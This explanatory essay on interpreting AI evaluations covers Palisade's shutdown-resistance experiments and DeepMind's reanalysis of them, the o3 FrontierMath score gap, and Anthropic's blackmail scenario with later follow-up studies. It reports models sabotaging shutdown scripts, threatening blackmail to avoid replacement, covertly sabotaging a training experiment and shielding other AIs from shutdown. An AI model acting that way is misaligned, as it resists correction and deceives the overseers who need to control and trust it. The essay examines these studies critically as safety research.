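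Leaked questions, a lenient judge and undetected cheating raise a score, so a capability result affected by them is an upper bound. Refusals and missing tools make it a lower bound. Evaluation awareness often lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour but can also raise it, so the direction of the effect needs to be checked before the rate is treated as a bound.

If evaluators know the direction and largest plausible size of a bias, they can give a range. Suppose the earlier 40% score has a standard error of 3 points, and trials on similar models show that a larger budget adds between 0 and 15 points. The score with the larger budget then lies between 40% and 55%, or between about 34% and 61% after allowing for chance. The old result is still good enough if a company has promised not to release a model that scores above 70%, but someone has to run the test again if the limit is 50%.

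### Palisade's shutdown experiments

A 2025 dispute concerned whether AI models resist being switched off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and, partway through, told each model that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run.

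Critics objected that the models had conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade then tried four clearer prompts. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs with a prompt instructing it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the environment from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

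| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| The same, and allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but the shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep asking for the next task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last two sets of instructions. In another version, the shutdown notice arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models again complied in every run. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. It still considered the behaviour a safety concern, because an agent that misreads its instructions can cause an accident.

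The DeepMind team counted anything except immediately asking for the next task as non-compliance, including saving work or reading a file, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The instructions also differed. DeepMind's clearest prompt told the model how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next task, so it added information as well as emphasis. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment. The two groups' results therefore mostly agree once the prompts match.

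Palisade replied with a larger study of thirteen models and argued that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Its most striking results came from xAI's Grok 4. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, and News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* together give five figures for it:

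| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown (user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task (user's message) | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction (user's message) | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (system prompt) | 97% |

The drop to 2% supports DeepMind's view that the behaviour depends heavily on the instructions. The 97% is harder to reconcile with that view, because models are supposed to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message. Palisade had already found the same pattern in OpenAI's models in July. Whatever causes it, a developer couldn't have guessed from the 72% that moving the instruction to the system prompt would make the behaviour more common.

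Palisade's original claim still holds, because some models did sabotage a shutdown that they had instructions to allow, and full compliance with a different prompt doesn't change that. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent one-week project, reproduced the result on o4-mini. It reports resistance in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Palisade's own figure for o4-mini was 23.4% of about 1,000 runs. The difference between the two rates with Palisade's prompt is a little more than two standard errors. Chance could explain a difference that large, though not easily, and the hosted model or some detail of the setup may have changed.

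The evidence for a survival drive is much weaker. Palisade raised it in July as one hypothesis among several. Telling models that they would "never run again" did increase resistance in every model Palisade tested. But DeepMind's similar warning had no effect once the priorities were clear. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the task so that the model would earn points for shutting down after the notice. With that prompt and a line much like "never run again", o3 resisted in none of 100 runs. The threat seems to matter mainly when it is unclear which instruction takes priority.

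Commenters on DeepMind's post disagreed about what the experiment implies. Some argued that disabling a shutdown script to finish a task reflects the same reasoning that would lead a more capable system to resist shutdown for almost any goal, and that a clear instruction fixes only one case. Others answered that a goal supplied in a prompt is far less worrying than one that a model keeps across tasks, because another line in the prompt can override it. More runs of the same experiment can't settle this, because both sides expect the same results from them.

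Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is little evidence that future systems would do so when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The models in the experiment weren't doing anything harmful, and they were tested on a single task. Thorstad adds that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance. That is true only of runs in which the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each resisted in at least 88% of runs.

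In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a different setting, a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions reduced the behaviour in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. So the behaviour isn't limited to the mathematics test, though its rate has to be measured separately in each new setting. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a guide from March 2026, lists conflicting instructions among the flaws that researchers should remove before they draw conclusions about a model's motives.

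### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created. The next-best model had solved 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports. Almost everything about the two runs could have differed:

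| | OpenAI's higher score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Result | More than 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Prerelease version | Public version |
| Problems | Possibly an older set of 180 | 290 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Inference budget | "Aggressive", in the words of OpenAI's research chief | Probably smaller |

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen making the remark about the budget. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, though some commentators treated the 10% as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two very different scores. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI got the higher ones, which could have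 involved extra computing power, tools, a better scaffold or a vote among many answers.

The gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, so it isn't chance. If the larger set kept all 180 older problems, the choice of problems can't explain the gap alone either. The public model solved about 29 of the 290 problems, and even if all 29 were among those 180, its score on them would be only 16%.

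The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold, the budget or some other difference, and there is evidence for more than one of these. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a prerelease version of o3 and described the public version as a different model that OpenAI had tuned for chat and products. But o3-mini shows a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool to Epoch AI's 11%. If both teams tested the same version of o3-mini, the setup alone can move a score by about 20 points.

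Repeated attempts could also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once in 20 runs.

Contamination may also be a problem. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but comparing its models' scores on those 50 with their scores on the rest would be a good test of whether it did.

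If the 25% score was genuine, it shows what an OpenAI system could do in December 2024, and Epoch AI's 10% for another version in another setup doesn't refute it. For someone deciding whether to use the public o3, the 10% is the relevant figure. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because a larger budget and a stronger scaffold both predictably raise a score.

The dispute is now hard to reopen. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI notes that it was not involved in OpenAI's runs, and it has since changed the benchmark. After one update, FrontierMath had 338 problems, according to Epoch AI. A newer model's score on that set can't be compared directly with either of the old scores.

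### The political dispute over the blackmail scenario

In May 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an employee planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In about 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. A follow-up study tested 16 models in similar scenarios, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites rates from 79% to 96%. That range can't cover every model and version of the scenario, since o3 and o4-mini resorted to blackmail far less often in the version that Anthropic modified for them.

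The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the follow-up study's lead author, described the method to Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If a model chose to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line to the scenario putting the chief executive on a plane. They kept closing off harmless ways to avoid replacement until blackmail was the best one left, though the model could still accept being replaced.

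Newspapers reported that an AI system resorts to blackmail when it faces removal, and the finding came up in Congress. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that it is easy to steer a model towards a result that will make headlines. In July, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute seemed to strengthen his case. It criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating what their results showed. Sacks cited the report as proof of "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines."

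Transformer quotes the institute's researchers as saying that they want more rigorous methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously, and that some of the criticisms don't apply to every study. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the blackmail study by saying that the team had always presented it as a stress test, not as normal use. Sören Mindermann, a co-author, agreed that machine learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but argued that fast, less rigorous exploration is also necessary because AI changes so quickly.

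Sacks's objection is a good one against anyone who quotes 84% as the chance that a deployed assistant will blackmail its user. The researchers chose the scenario because it produced blackmail, so the rate is far higher than a random sample of office work would give. But the objection doesn't refute the claim that these models could blackmail someone without being told to, because showing that a behaviour is possible requires testing where it is likely. The institute's demand for control conditions matters most for a third claim, about why the models did it, because a model that is playing along with an obvious story needs a different remedy from one that is protecting itself.

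Politicians have overstated Palisade's findings in a similar way. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* quotes Representative Scott Perry, who told a House hearing that AI had sometimes furthered its own goals over those of the people who wrote its code. But in the shutdown experiments, the models pursued the goal the user had given them. Palisade acknowledges that most research of this kind produces existence proofs, from which we learn less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

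Later experiments have filled in some of the missing conditions:

- **A legitimate way to object.** *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a study by Gomez in which a channel for escalating concerns cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. Two models still made coercive threats when nothing endangered their goals or their autonomy, which self-preservation can't explain.
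- **Less pressure to achieve a goal.** Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that companies almost never write such prompts in practice.
- **Newer models.** *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and got mostly refusals. Its plan had been to test whether a new way of prompting would reduce harmful actions, but there was too little harm left to reduce. It concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

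These results lower the estimate of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. Of the three, the refusals by newer models are the weakest evidence of better behaviour in general, because the scenario had been public for a year and developers had worked on it. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz work that Kahn describes also limits DeepMind's explanation, because all seven models it tested acted to protect other AI models from shutdown even though the prompts didn't stress the goal.

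In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. They note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of their new scenarios, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to a training experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

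The researchers interpret these numbers more cautiously than many readers did in 2025. They had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found a version in which it would commit sabotage. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for Gemini's rate is also wide, from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never sabotaged anything in its 20 runs could still do so up to 14% of the time. Lynch and colleagues therefore say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank models by how often it happens.

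### When developers may rely on an old result

Evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluations or specifies how extensive they should be. The leaders of six AI companies had just signed a promise to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent evaluator. Such promises leave the companies a lot of say over when an old result is good enough. Transformer quotes a warning from Apollo Research that companies may go to court over a decision that stops them from deploying a model, which makes it especially important that the evaluation behind the decision is trustworthy.

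The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires "state-of-the-art model evaluations". As methods improve, an evaluation that found no dangerous capability may meet that standard in March but not a year later, when evaluators have better scaffolds and larger budgets.

The Code, as published in July 2025, also lets a developer class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it has fully assessed an earlier model and judged that risk acceptable. The developer can then skip some duties, such as bringing in independent evaluators. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no difference between the models that would likely increase the risk.

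This condition compares two results, so a difference in setup can determine whether it is met. If engineers spent weeks getting the best performance from the earlier model and gave the new one a single quick run, the new model could pass while being more dangerous. A more dangerous model could also pass if the test is small, since ruling out an increase of more than 2 points took about 2,190 questions in the earlier example. A developer that wants to rely on its earlier assessment should therefore use the same items, budget and elicitation for both models, and choose the margin in advance.
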